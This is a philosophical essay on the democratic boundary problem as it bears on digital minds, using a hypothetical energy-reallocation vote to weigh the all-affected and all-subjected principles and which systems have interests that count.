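# Who should vote when resource decisions affect digital minds

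## What the boundary problem is and how it arises for digital minds

A democracy is a group of people who govern themselves together, so any theory of democracy needs an account of who belongs to the group. Political theorists call the group the demos, the set of beings entitled to take part in a democratic decision, and call the question of who belongs to it the boundary problem. It comes up when a region wants to secede, when a state considers giving the vote to resident foreigners, and in much smaller matters. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, mentions a local referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm. Only city residents could vote, and many thought regular commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too.

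Northern Ireland is a harder example. An old-style Unionist would put a treaty on its future to the voters of the United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist regards those boundaries as arbitrary and such a referendum as a kind of international gerrymandering. Arrhenius points out that both may be dedicated democrats. They agree that a vote should settle the matter but disagree about who should vote.

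Nearly all of this literature concerns human beings. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, lists geography, citizenship, immigration status, criminal history, age and mental disability among the factors that theorists have discussed, and notes that they have less often asked about future persons, non-human animals or artificial intelligence. Digital minds, which run on computer hardware and have, or may have, interests that matter for their own sake, are among the less discussed cases. They would need electricity and hardware, and humans would want the same electricity for other things, so somebody would have to divide it. If the division goes to a vote, can the vote be legitimate if only humans take part? And must the electorate include minds that nobody has created yet?

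### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Robert Dahl, the American political scientist, complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up the people. A vote can't settle the question, because that vote needs an electorate too. Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether the digital minds on its servers may vote on energy policy. If only humans vote in it, the country has already treated digital minds as outsiders, and if digital minds vote too, it has already let them in. An earlier referendum to choose the electorate for this one would have the same problem, and so would the one before that.

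Frederick Whelan gave the best-known statement of the regress in a 1983 paper. Arrhenius (2004) quotes the passage in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. Whelan was attacking the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision relevantly affects. (Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone whom the decision binds through law, authority or coercion.) Whelan argued that before the affected can vote on an issue, someone must decide who they are. That earlier decision will strongly influence the later one, so it should be democratic too. But then the affected should make it, and nobody has yet established who they are. Whelan concluded that the principle requires something logically and procedurally impossible, and that people should moderate their claims for democracy as the sole foundation of legitimate government. Dahl (1989)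 also thought that democratic theory could not solve the problem from within. Miller (2020) writes in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that a bounded democracy apparently "cannot be democratic all the way down".

In the volume Bowman edited, Robert Goodin points to Whelan's admission that a community's procedures may be impeccable even though an earlier, undemocratic decision about who belongs has, in a sense, determined the outcomes.

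Arrhenius thinks that Whelan begs the question by assuming that a vote must determine who is affected. A theory of interests and an analysis of how each option would affect those interests could determine this instead. Just as no utilitarian believes that the principle of maximising well-being must itself define well-being, a democrat need not believe that voters must define what counts as being affected. Arrhenius treats the all-affected principle as part of an ideal for judging real procedures, and such an ideal can be correct even if no state could draw up a new electorate for every decision. He adds in a footnote that, even if a principle did need a democratic decision behind it, the regress would obviously end once everybody was included.

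That seems a good answer to the charge of logical impossibility. But it helps less with digital minds than with the human cases Arrhenius is discussing. Everyone agrees that foreigners have interests, so the theory is needed only to determine which of those interests a decision affects. With digital minds, it is first needed to establish that they have interests at all, and people are likely to fight over the theory as hard as they now fight over borders. Stopping at "everybody" does little to settle a dispute over who counts as somebody. An official also has to draw up the electoral roll, and a correct theory of interests does not by itself give her the authority to leave a name off it.

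According to Miller, people who think the boundary problem is insoluble respond in one of two ways. The conservative response is to keep existing units, since any new boundary would be as arbitrary as the old one. The radical response is to treat every boundary as open to challenge from those outside it. Applied to digital minds, the conservative response would limit the vote to humans by default, while the radical response would let digital minds keep contesting their exclusion. Miller finds neither satisfactory. States have redrawn boundaries in ways that made democracy work better, which is a reason not to keep every existing boundary. A demos under permanent challenge may also be too unstable to make coherent decisions over time.

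### Legitimacy, justice and consent

Legitimacy here means the standing that a decision has because those with the right to make it did so. Justice concerns the content of the decision. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, separates three questions that one can ask about any decision: who should make it, how they should go about it, and what they should decide. Her simplest case is a man called Marc who is giving money to charity. The money is his, so the choice is his, and nothing in that reasoning depends on his choosing well. In a university appointment, the right panel can follow the right procedure and still hire someone who disappoints. (Valentini doubts that any single principle tells us who should decide in every case. She thinks it depends on the practice at hand and the values behind it.)

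A just decision can also lack legitimacy. For example, an engineer who controls the power grid might divide electricity between humans and digital minds exactly as justice requires, but without asking anyone. Her decision would lack legitimacy because she had no right to make it.

If digital minds' interests count for as much as human interests do, whoever decides must take them into account, but it does not follow that digital minds must have a vote. Miller makes this point about people with the example of a selection committee, which owes every candidate impartial consideration even though nobody thinks the candidates should sit on it. Similarly, a human electorate might owe digital minds a just share of the energy without owing them a vote, although human voters might not actually provide that share.

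The word "should" is also ambiguous. Arrhenius distinguishes three questions one might be asking about who should have a right to take part. The first is who should have it all things considered, including peace, prosperity and freedom. The second is whether there is a reason in favour of inclusion, which other values could outweigh. The third is only what would make the procedure more democratic, which is a question about the concept of democracy and implies no recommendation. So a person could consistently think that a humans-only vote on energy is less democratic than a mixed one and that humans should go ahead with it anyway, perhaps because she expects the mixed vote to end in famine.

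Having a vote is different from individually consenting to the result. Voters on the losing side of an election did not agree to the result, but few people conclude that it binds only the winners. Membership of the demos gives each voter influence. Arrhenius suggests that a person has some influence over a choice between A and B if there is a possible pattern of other people's preferences in which A wins if and only if that person prefers it. Majority rule gives every voter this influence, because the others might split evenly, and it gives no voter a veto. A unanimity rule would give everyone a veto, but how large a majority a decision needs is a separate question from who belongs to the electorate.

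Consent would be a strange test to apply to beings whose makers can choose their preferences. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask whether it is procedurally objectionable to engineer the preferences of new digital minds so that they agree to privileges for humans. They leave the question partly open. They suggest that this differs from shaping a child partly because a programmer may have no neutral default and must give the mind some preferences.

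### Why digital minds and humans could compete for resources

Shulman and Bostrom wrote about dividing resources between humans and digital minds, and mentioned voting only in passing. They assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious and have moral status, so its interests would matter in their own right. All their claims about competition depend on this assumption.

Their argument begins with how fast digital minds could reproduce. Anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, and manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost. Population growth that would take humans centuries could therefore happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. If producers keep adding digital workers until the last one earns only what it costs to run, and natural resources limit further growth, wages may fall towards a machine's subsistence level,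 which might be too low for a human to live on. Many humans would then depend on transfer payments just as the number of other claimants was growing rapidly.

Digital minds would probably also need few resources. They need no housing or transport, do not fall ill or age biologically, and can use virtual goods, which tend to cost less than physical ones. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life. They think that if the ratio were anything like this, there would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds in a time of scarcity.

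Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". The term replaces the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which they find pejorative. Besides having low living costs, a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary by running on faster hardware, which could let it live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers could also give it preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a certain red button at least once. They might also give it pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that there was little evolutionary pressure for humans to develop such pleasures, because an animal can lose all its remaining chances of reproducing within moments in a fire, while no single meal affects those chances as much per second.

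Some of these routes rest on contested philosophy. The red button matters only if satisfied preferences make a life go better, and intense pleasure matters most if well-being consists in pleasure. The routes based on numbers and low living costs assume much less. They depend mainly on the assumptions that a digital mind's life matters about as much as a human's and that cost matters when resources are scarce.

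The simplest version of utilitarianism implies that once super-beneficiaries exist, humans ought to hand over everything to them, and perish if they are no longer useful. Most people will reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that more widely accepted principles also create problems, and they give universal basic income as an example. Suppose a government pays everyone the same stipend out of taxes, to make up for the jobs that AI has taken, and digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans. To use invented numbers, suppose the fund is just large enough to keep 20 million humans alive. If 10 million humans share it, each gets twice what they need to live. If 90 million digital minds are added, each recipient gets a fifth of what a human needs. At the cost ratio of 120 to 1, that payment covers a digital mind's living costs 24 times over, and the surplus could pay for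 more copies, who would also claim stipends.

Paying recipients according to how much they gain from the money makes things worse for humans, because the fund would then buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Shulman and Bostrom see only two ways to avoid this. A government could favour humans over digital minds that have equal moral status and greater need, limit how fast digital minds reproduce, or do both. Such limits would infringe reproductive liberty if the government imposed them on humans.

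They do think that both sides could do well. They compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that from an ordinary human point of view, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A. This second estimate assumes that digital minds would make the economy many orders of magnitude larger. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, the 0.01% that C gives humans would be a hundred times everything they have now. Shulman and Bostrom therefore favour making C more likely at the expense of both A and B. Doing so hedges against the possibility that one's moral theory is mistaken, gives some weight to people with other theories, and gives both parties a reason to cooperate.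 The case fails without this growth, because 0.01% of an economy of the present size would leave humans destitute, and C would be almost the same as B.

This argument concerns outcomes and leaves open who has the right to choose policy C. A human legislature could adopt C for the reasons just given, and so could a company that owned the data centres, or a digital majority. In a brief discussion of politics, Shulman and Bostrom write that democratic principles would entitle prolific digital minds to political control, including control over transfer payments and property rights, because they would be an enormous supermajority of the population. That is true only if digital minds belong to the demos. Who belongs to the demos also affects whether C would last, since a later majority could vote to take back the human share. Shulman and Bostrom regard keeping such a bargain stable as the greater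 challenge, and they mention creating a supermajority of digital minds who want to uphold it as one approach.

### The reallocation vote

Suppose that, in a territory of 10 million humans, someone proposes moving most of the humans' energy supply to 90 million digital minds. Of the humans, 3 million favour the proposal and 7 million oppose it. All 90 million digital minds would favour it. Everyone with a vote uses it, each vote counts equally, and a simple majority wins. This example leaves aside whether copies of one mind should each have a full vote.

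The proposal fails with 30% of the vote if only humans vote, but passes with 93% (93 million of 100 million votes) if the digital minds vote too. The humans vote the same way in both cases, so the choice of electorate decides the result.

Human opponents outnumber supporters by 4 million, so the proposal would pass if only 4 million and one digital minds, fewer than one in twenty of the total, were allowed to vote and all of them voted for it. If all 90 million voted, it would pass with the support of just over 52% of them.

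Arrhenius gives a similar example with human voters. The United States government plans to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, either over the Nevada desert, where the fallout will harm only US citizens, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind will carry it only to Mexicans. It holds a referendum of US citizens, and the vast majority choose the border. If existing state boundaries determine who belongs to the demos, this is an impeccable democratic decision, and Arrhenius takes that as a reason to reject the idea that state boundaries settle membership. But his example is easier than the reallocation vote, because the Americans could have avoided harming Mexicans by not testing. In the reallocation vote, if digital minds have interests, one group or the other will go without energy no matter who votes, and for the humans that could mean going without heating or food.

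The phrase "their energy supply" in the example also implies that the energy belongs to the humans. Miller argues that the boundary problem has three parts: who is included in the deciding body, where and to whom its decisions apply, and which issues it may decide. The reallocation vote therefore raises the question of what may be voted on, as well as who may vote. Perhaps the 10 million may vote on their own household supply but have no right to vote on the electricity that keeps another mind running.

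Requiring everyone's consent would not settle the matter. The proposal would fail under either electorate, because 7 million humans object to it. But if the present division of energy also required digital minds' consent, they could refuse it, and it would continue only because it was already in place.

The example has three versions, depending on when the digital minds exist. Existing minds are already running on voting day. Expected minds will be created whatever the outcome of the vote, perhaps because the hardware is on order and enough power to run them at a low level is already under contract. Conditional minds will be created only if the proposal passes.

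| Version | On voting day | If the proposal passes | If the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing minds | Already running | Continue with much more energy | Continue with what they have |
| Expected minds | Not yet created | Come into existence with ample energy | Come into existence with little energy |
| Conditional minds | Not yet created | Come into existence | Never exist |

The 93% figure means something different in each version. Existing minds could cast their own votes, if they are capable of political judgment. Expected and conditional minds could not, so a proxy would have to vote on their behalf, and the 90 million votes in favour would be the proxy's estimate of what the minds would want. In the conditional version, if the 90 million are included through proxies, the proposal passes and the minds come to exist, whereas if they are excluded, it fails and they never do,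 so either choice of electorate seems justified by the population that results.

Real proposals would probably mix the three versions. Suppose 5 million of the 90 million digital minds were already running, and the existence of the rest depended on the vote. If the 5 million had votes, the proposal would pass by 8 million to 7 million, and the other 85 million would be created without anyone having to decide whether they belonged to the electorate.

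## The case for including every mind whose interests are affected

The most obvious reason for letting the 90 million digital minds vote on the reallocation is that they have so much at stake. The all-affected principle turns this reason into a general rule. It comes from a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, which Fung and Gray give in English as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all" in *The All-Affected Principle*. Condorelli, in *Quod omnes tangit, debet ab omnibus approbari*, traces the maxim to a rule of private law about guardianship. The maxim spread in the later twelfth century, and for hundreds of years people used it in arguments about how rulers should exercise power. In 1298, Pope Boniface VIII put a version without the word "similarly" at the end of a collection of church law.

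The modern principle gives everyone affected a say but doesn't require everyone's approval. The Roman wording also covers only what touches everyone similarly, so it doesn't fit the reallocation vote, which is on a proposal to take energy from one group and give it to another.

Many writers credit the modern version of this principle to Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. He thought this was the best general principle of inclusion anyone was likely to find, and he saw it behind slogans such as "No taxation without representation". Fung and Gray recount that he had doubts almost immediately. School policy and zoning affect a city's residents in different ways, so he wondered whether the electorate would have to change with the subject. A friend in Latin America had also told him, half seriously,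 that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

Arrhenius uses more everyday examples to show the principle's appeal. The school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is none of Icelanders' business, but the hair spray that Waco's teachers use is their business if it destroys the ozone layer. He also mentions the nuclear plants on Sweden's south coast, just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish law on maintaining the plants doesn't bind the Danes, but he thinks they are justified in wanting a say.

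### Why having a stake might earn a vote

According to *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* (Bengtson 2021), supporters of the principle usually argue either that having a say gives people a chance to protect their interests or that it lets them govern themselves.

The argument from protection is that people who decide for others often misjudge what those others need, and lose little when they do. Existing digital minds seem to badly need the protection of a vote. A human voter knows what a cold house is like but has little idea what it is like for a digital mind to run at a tenth of its normal speed, or whether it is like anything. She also has an incentive to conclude that it doesn't matter much.

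Self-government is a separate reason for inclusion, because someone can look after your interests well and still run your life. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, bases the principle on self-determination (governing oneself together with others) and self-development (developing the capabilities one needs to realise one's potential). A kind human government might give digital minds all the energy they could use, but they would still depend on it staying kind.

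Together these reasons make a fairly strong argument. Suppose that a digital mind's interests count as a human's do, and that humans should have a vote on energy because the result affects their interests and their control over their own lives. Then anyone who wants to deny the vote to a digital mind in the same position needs to point to a difference that justifies this. It isn't obvious that running on silicon instead of neurons does.

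The case for including digital minds depends partly on whether possible gains count as well as possible losses. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, takes it as clear that only harms can create a right to participate. If he is right, the principle might support a humans-only vote, because the proposal harms only humans compared with the present division of energy. Digital minds gain if it passes and keep what they have if it fails. Bengtson argues that gains must count too, since both of the usual reasons for the principle apply to gains. This seems right. Someone waiting for a kidney has an interest in how a hospital decides who gets one, even though she doesn't have the kidney yet. Counting only harms would also make who can vote depend on the present division of energy, when the vote is supposed to decide whether that division should continue.

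### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

Robert Goodin accepts the principle, and in an influential 2007 article he worked out what he thinks it commits its supporters to. He starts with a problem of timing. The principle is most naturally read as giving a vote to everyone whose situation the decision changes. Nobody could draw up that electoral roll until the vote was over, because whose situation changes depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes.

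Lagerspetz illustrates the problem with a choice between two options, one that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. On the natural reading, only A should have had a vote if the first option wins, and only B if the second wins, although both had something at stake before the decision.

The reallocation vote gives even odder results. If only humans vote, the proposal fails and everyone keeps the energy they had. Since the decision changed nobody's situation, neither the digital minds nor the humans had a right to vote. If digital minds vote too, the proposal passes and changes everyone's situation, so everyone turns out to have had a right to vote.

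Goodin's solution is to give a say to everyone whom any of the options could affect, whichever option wins. For the reallocation vote, this means all 10 million humans and all 90 million existing minds, and an official could work that out before polling day.

But somebody also has to decide which options go on the ballot. The territory's ballot could have included selling its power abroad, building a second grid, or shutting down every server. Energy or money that goes to one use could have gone to another, so people who would have benefited from a missing option also have an interest in the agenda. Goodin therefore gives them a say in what people vote on, and in proposals about what to propose. He concludes that, ideally, nearly every person on earth would have a vote on nearly every decision made anywhere.

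Goodin admits this is impractical and suggests looking for feasible arrangements that come as close to it as possible. Lagerspetz doubts that this helps. People took up the all-affected principle because they wanted a way to draw boundaries, and Goodin's ideal has none. We also can't use it to determine which smaller electorate is second best. If the whole world can't vote on a matter, a country isn't necessarily a better electorate than a town, since the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one. A utilitarian can rank imperfect rules by how much well-being they produce, but there is no similar measure of how close an electorate comes to Goodin's ideal. By this reasoning, an electorate of 100 million humans and digital minds isn't better than one of 10 million humans just because it is closer to including everyone.

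Goodin also thinks including too many voters does no harm. If people with nothing at stake vote randomly, their votes should cancel out and leave the decision to those with a stake. Lagerspetz replies that if a million unaffected people voted alongside 1,000 affected ones, the million might vote from prejudice or from opinions about how their neighbours should live.

Even if all of the million voted by tossing coins, their votes would not cancel exactly. The typical gap between heads and tails would be about 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. The 1,000 people with a stake would therefore lose about 16% of the time even if they voted unanimously. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would lose about 42% of the time. The votes of copies of one digital mind might cancel even less, because the copies might all vote the same way. So anyone who extends the vote to digital systems has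 a reason to leave out those with nothing at stake.

### Narrower versions

Someone can accept the all-affected principle without sharing all of Goodin's conclusions. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, say that any complete version must specify whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether the effects must be actual, probable or possible.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, counts only the foreseeable effects of decisions a state has the legal authority and capacity to make. This avoids the timing problem, because a state's powers don't depend on how a particular vote turns out. It also avoids giving people a say over things the state could never do. If the territory's government controls the grid, it can foreseeably cut power to the servers, so existing minds on those servers would belong to the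 demos, though digital minds on another country's grid might not. His version concerns the demos that governs a state, so a digital mind that qualified would presumably vote on more than energy.

Warren instead narrows the principle by the kind of interest affected. In his reading, people have a claim to inclusion when a decision affects their essential interests in self-determination and self-development. Food, shelter and education affect those interests, while failing to get a seat at a new film does not. He would also give more influence to those with more at stake, and he doesn't think influence must always take the form of a vote.

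Warren doesn't discuss digital minds here, and his version might help them less than one would expect. A digital mind needs enough electricity to keep running roughly as a human needs food, but electricity beyond that could be more like the cinema. If existing digital minds already have enough to live decently, the proposal would improve their lives but could leave humans without heating, in which case the humans would have the stronger claim to influence the result. If the present supply is so small that digital minds are paused for most of the year, both groups have essential interests at stake.

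Arrhenius's version is less definite because it leaves the question of who is affected to a theory of interests. He points out that we then can't tell how democratic an institution is without knowing what interests people have. So two officials could agree on who took part in the reallocation vote, what the result was and what each server was doing, but still disagree about whether the vote was democratic, because one thinks the servers contain minds with interests and the other doesn't.

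### Which systems have interests that count

In 2022, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg applied the boundary problem to artificial intelligence. They argue that being affected by a decision can't be enough for inclusion in the demos. Political decisions already affect AI systems by regulating their use, but a decision to build a dam also affects the trees in the valley, so a rule that gave a vote to everything affected would include the trees.

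Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg borrow the philosopher John Basl's distinction between teleo interests and psychological interests. A teleo interest is one that something has because its organisation directs it towards a goal. A tree has a teleo interest in water, a virus in finding a host, and a chess program in whatever helps it win. A psychological interest, such as an animal's interest in avoiding pain, depends on having a mental life. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think democratic theorists have assumed, usually without saying so, that only psychological interests count.

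They call a being whose interests deserve political concern in their own right a political patient. A government can have good reasons to protect things that aren't political patients, such as a river people swim in or a navigation system ships depend on. In both cases, people's interests justify the protection, and neither the river nor the navigation system has a claim of its own to be included.

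Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg consider two accounts of what makes something a political patient. One requires autonomy, the capacity to set ends and act on them. In Kim Angell's version, only people's interest in leading an autonomous life counts, which would explain why children and tourists don't get a vote. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg object that if only autonomous beings were political patients, the interests of young children and some people with intellectual disabilities wouldn't deserve any political consideration. Few people believe that, even if they think toddlers shouldn't vote.

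The other account requires consciousness, meaning a capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg find this account more plausible. It includes children and many animals, and would include any AI system that became conscious. In 2022 they regarded existing AI as not conscious.

This test isn't neutral, however, because someone who thinks that satisfying a preference benefits its owner, even if the owner feels nothing, would want to include some systems that aren't conscious. Rainer Bauböck, another political theorist, requires a sense of selfhood and a capacity for purposive action in addition to sentience.

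Magaña (2024), in *Nonhuman Animals and the All Affected Interests Principle*, argues that applying the principle to animals requires some moral assumptions about which interests matter. He tries to keep these assumptions modest by starting with mammals' interest in avoiding pain and suffering, which he thinks one can defend without a complete theory of animal rights. He leaves open the cases of animals whose interests people reasonably disagree about. Digital minds are closer to those cases than to mammals, because they may not offer the evidence of interests that other mammals do by sharing our nervous systems and evolutionary history.

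### Three kinds of digital system in the reallocation vote

To see how the two conditions differ, consider three systems that might be running on the territory's servers.

An optimiser that plans freight routes and feels nothing has teleo interests, because it uses energy and pursues a goal, but it fails the consciousness condition. A simple optimiser would also fail the autonomy condition, since its makers fixed its goal. A more advanced one might make long-term plans and revise its own goals. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg acknowledge that the autonomy condition seems to include such an AI even if it has no interest in being autonomous. This is a further reason to doubt that autonomy is the right condition, since a system could meet it without the outcome mattering to it.

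A system might suffer when its power drops but be unable to understand a proposal or compare it with another. It would meet the consciousness condition but not the autonomy condition. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg call such an AI a "mere patient" and compare it to an animal. Humans would have to take its suffering into account, but it couldn't use a vote.

An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and talk as that person does. If it is conscious, it satisfies both conditions, and it could follow the campaign and decide how to vote about as well as the person could. But if consciousness requires a biological brain, an emulation might be only an optimiser that can talk. Asking it wouldn't settle whether it is conscious, because a faithful copy would say that it was either way.

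Suppose that, of the 90 million existing minds in the reallocation vote, 60 million turn out to be advanced optimisers, 27 million can suffer but can't deliberate, and 3 million are conscious emulations. The optimisers aren't minds in the sense that matters here, but the people who named the proposal didn't know that. The humans still vote 3 million to 7 million, and every digital vote is in favour.

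| Which digital systems count | Digital votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything with teleo interests | 90 million | 93 million | 7 million | Passes |
| Autonomous systems, conscious or not | 63 million | 66 million | 7 million | Passes |
| Conscious minds, with proxies voting for those that can't deliberate | 30 million | 33 million | 7 million | Passes |
| Conscious minds that can deliberate | 3 million | 6 million | 7 million | Fails |

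The consciousness condition removes two thirds of the digital votes, and the proposal still passes. The result depends on whether anyone votes for the 27 million minds that can suffer but can't deliberate. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think a plausible view must require agency as well as patiency. Supporters of the all-affected principle usually want to give people influence, and only an agent can exercise influence. That would justify denying the 27 million a ballot, but it wouldn't make their suffering matter less.

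The mixture also affects whether the proposal is good. If 60 million of the intended recipients feel nothing and have no other interests that count, energy sent to them benefits only those who use their work. A better proposal might send energy only to the 30 million conscious minds, and more of the humans might support it.

### Whether inclusion would have any limit

Critics often reject the principle Goodin started from because it leads to his conclusion that everyone should have a vote on everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point with an example in which several people want to marry a woman who loves someone else. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but they don't get to vote on it.

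Warren replies that democracy rests on each person's equal claim to self-determination, and that a vote on whom the woman marries would violate hers. He thinks the argument about limitlessness depends on the assumptions that every effect entitles people to an equal say and that this say must be a vote. If only essential interests count, and people can also exert influence through public argument, legal standing, protest or advocacy groups, the absurd conclusion doesn't follow.

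His reply works well for marriage but is harder to apply to energy. Control over whom one marries is part of governing one's own life, and so is having enough heat and food. But a human territory's control over all the energy it happens to possess isn't obviously like either. A human who says that digital minds have no more right to vote on the grid than the suitors have to vote on the wedding is assuming that the grid belongs to humans. Showing that it does would require a separate argument about ownership or self-rule.

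The worry about limits also has less force for existing minds on the territory's servers than for most of the cases that trouble Goodin's critics. The measure on the ballot would change these minds' power supply, so we can see that they have a stake without tracing effects through world markets. The worry is more serious for systems elsewhere, which might claim a vote because the territory could have sent its energy to them.

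### Whether consideration would be enough

Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a way of deciding who votes, but he accepts a weaker principle that people have at least some right to be heard on decisions that significantly affect their lives. Depending on the setting, they might be able to demand information, complain, appeal or sue. Firms, universities and hospitals often consult the people their decisions affect without giving each of them an equal vote.

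Lagerspetz thinks equal votes make sense only within the modern state, where a government acts in the name of all its citizens. A law on conscripts may have no effect on a middle-aged professor, but it still concerns him as a citizen because his representatives made it on his behalf. If the US government affects him more than his own does, he accepts that it may have a duty to consider his interests, but he doesn't claim a vote in its elections.

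On this view, existing minds might be entitled to present evidence about the energy proposal and challenge it in court, but only humans would vote. Magaña similarly suggests that animals' interests could be represented politically without giving animals the vote. He mentions an arrangement that Claudio López-Guerra has considered for foreigners, in which countries' representatives can speak but not vote in each other's legislatures.

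Supporters of a vote can reply that having your interests considered is worth little when the people considering them want the same resource. The selection committee in Miller's example owes every candidate impartial consideration, but its members aren't applying for the job, whereas the human voters want the energy themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a humans-only vote to be impartial. But it doesn't show that digital minds should have the deciding votes, because they want the energy too. If having a stake makes voters bad judges, a joint electorate of 100 million has the same problem, and an outside arbitrator might do better than either electorate.

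There may also be ways to give digital minds a fair position without a shared vote. Miklósi (2012) argues in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* that when people are affected by a decision without having a say, the wrong is sometimes inequality rather than exclusion. Applied to the reallocation vote, the objection might be that humans control the electricity digital minds depend on, while digital minds control nothing humans depend on. Two grids of similar quality, each run by its own users, would remove that inequality, as would giving each side control of something the other needs. Neither would help the 27 million minds that can't deliberate, unless somebody ran their part of the grid for them.

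### Whether the principle has a ground

A more basic criticism is that the principle lacks a justification. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, consider five answers to why being affected by a decision should give someone a right to take part in it. Three come from the literature and appeal to protecting interests, self-government and welfare. The other two, equal relations and fairness, are their own proposals. They argue that all five fail, and conclude that people should withhold belief in the principle, look for a reason that nobody has yet identified, or do both.

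The reallocation vote shows why each of the three familiar answers is at least incomplete. A vote protects the interests of people who can win, but if everyone votes, the humans who oppose the proposal have 7 million votes and lose most of their energy. A constitutional guarantee of enough energy to live on would protect them better, and would also protect digital minds in a territory where only humans voted. The argument from self-government has a similar problem, since a human who is outvoted in an electorate of 100 million may feel that she governs herself less than before.

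Arrhenius doubts Frederick Whelan's suggestion that the all-affected principle might follow from utilitarianism if we assume that people are the best judges of their own happiness. Excluding some people could produce the most happiness if the others gained more than the excluded lost. If digital minds are super-beneficiaries, a utilitarian might even want to exclude humans, who would otherwise vote against sending the energy where it would do the most good.

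A supporter can answer that a reason for including people may apply in some circumstances and not others. Where no constitution guarantees digital minds any energy, and the voters would gain by cutting them off, a vote may be the best protection they can get. Existing minds then have a real claim to a vote, but that claim would weaken if they gained a reliable guarantee, so it is less than the general right that Dahl had in mind.

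Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy* that nobody can say who belongs to the demos without first saying why democracy is valuable. If its value lies in free discussion among equals, the 3 million emulations could take part but the 27 million mere patients couldn't. If it lies in securing a fair distribution, the mere patients would matter just as much, and somebody would have to make sure the outcome reflected their interests. Arrhenius notes that if democracy is valuable because it finds correct answers, what matters is whether a voter is more likely than chance to be right, not whether the decision affects them. An emulation might know more than a human about what digital minds need but still be a poor judge of what humans need.

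Fung and Gray describe a more modest use for the principle, as a "democratic tripwire". If a decision harms someone's important interests and she has no influence over it, there is reason to investigate, even if the problem turns out to be a violation of rights or some other injustice. The principle could play this role without being the foundation of democracy. A humans-only vote that cut off power to 30 million conscious minds would certainly warrant investigation.

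The charge of groundlessness also doesn't support limiting the vote to humans. If a stake in the energy supply doesn't entitle digital minds to vote on it, it doesn't entitle humans to either, even when their heating is at risk. Humans would need another basis for their votes, such as being bound by the territory's laws, and those laws might also bind some of the digital minds on its servers.

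## The case for including only minds that are bound by the decision

If the territory votes to ration electricity, its residents must keep to the ration, and anyone who takes more may face a fine. Under the all-subjected principle, they get a vote because the decision binds them in this way. Having a lot at stake is neither necessary nor sufficient for a vote.

The principle rests on the idea that a democracy is accountable to those it rules. People must obey a law whether or not they agree with it, and if they had no part in making it, they live under other people's orders. Supporters of the principle see this as a loss of freedom even when the orders are kind and sensible. Some describe it as a loss of autonomy (running your own life) and others as domination (being at the mercy of someone who isn't accountable to you).

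Limiting the vote to those bound by a decision helps with several problems facing the all-affected principle. In Nozick's example, the men who propose to the same woman get no vote on whom she marries, because her choice disappoints them without ordering them to do anything. A state's laws bind roughly the same people from year to year, so the state doesn't need a new electoral roll for each ballot. Being bound also gives a reason for equal votes, since a law can bind everyone in the same way even when some have far more at stake.

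Political theorists developed the principle for human beings, but the argument doesn't depend on biology. If the territory requires digital minds to pay tax on their earnings, keep other people's data private and slow down when the grid is short of power, those minds seem to have the same complaint about a humans-only vote as a disenfranchised human would.

### Three ways of being subject to a law

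The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that the state owes everyone it coerces a say in how it uses its force, because coercion invades their autonomy. He applied this to border controls, which coerce foreigners as well as citizens. His argument covers only beings that can form and pursue projects of their own, because nothing else has the kind of autonomy that coercion invades.

Goodin argued in 2016 that being subject to the law is a purely formal matter. On his view, a law binds you if it applies to you, whether or not you accept it, so a single law can bind a surprising number of people. Valentini points out that US law forbids everyone to steal on US territory, so someone living in Germany is always subject to that law.

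Beckman builds on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that every legal system claims legitimate authority. A robber only threatens people, but a state's officials also present its orders as ones that people ought to obey. On Beckman's reading, the demos consists of everyone to whom the state makes that claim, even if the claim is false.

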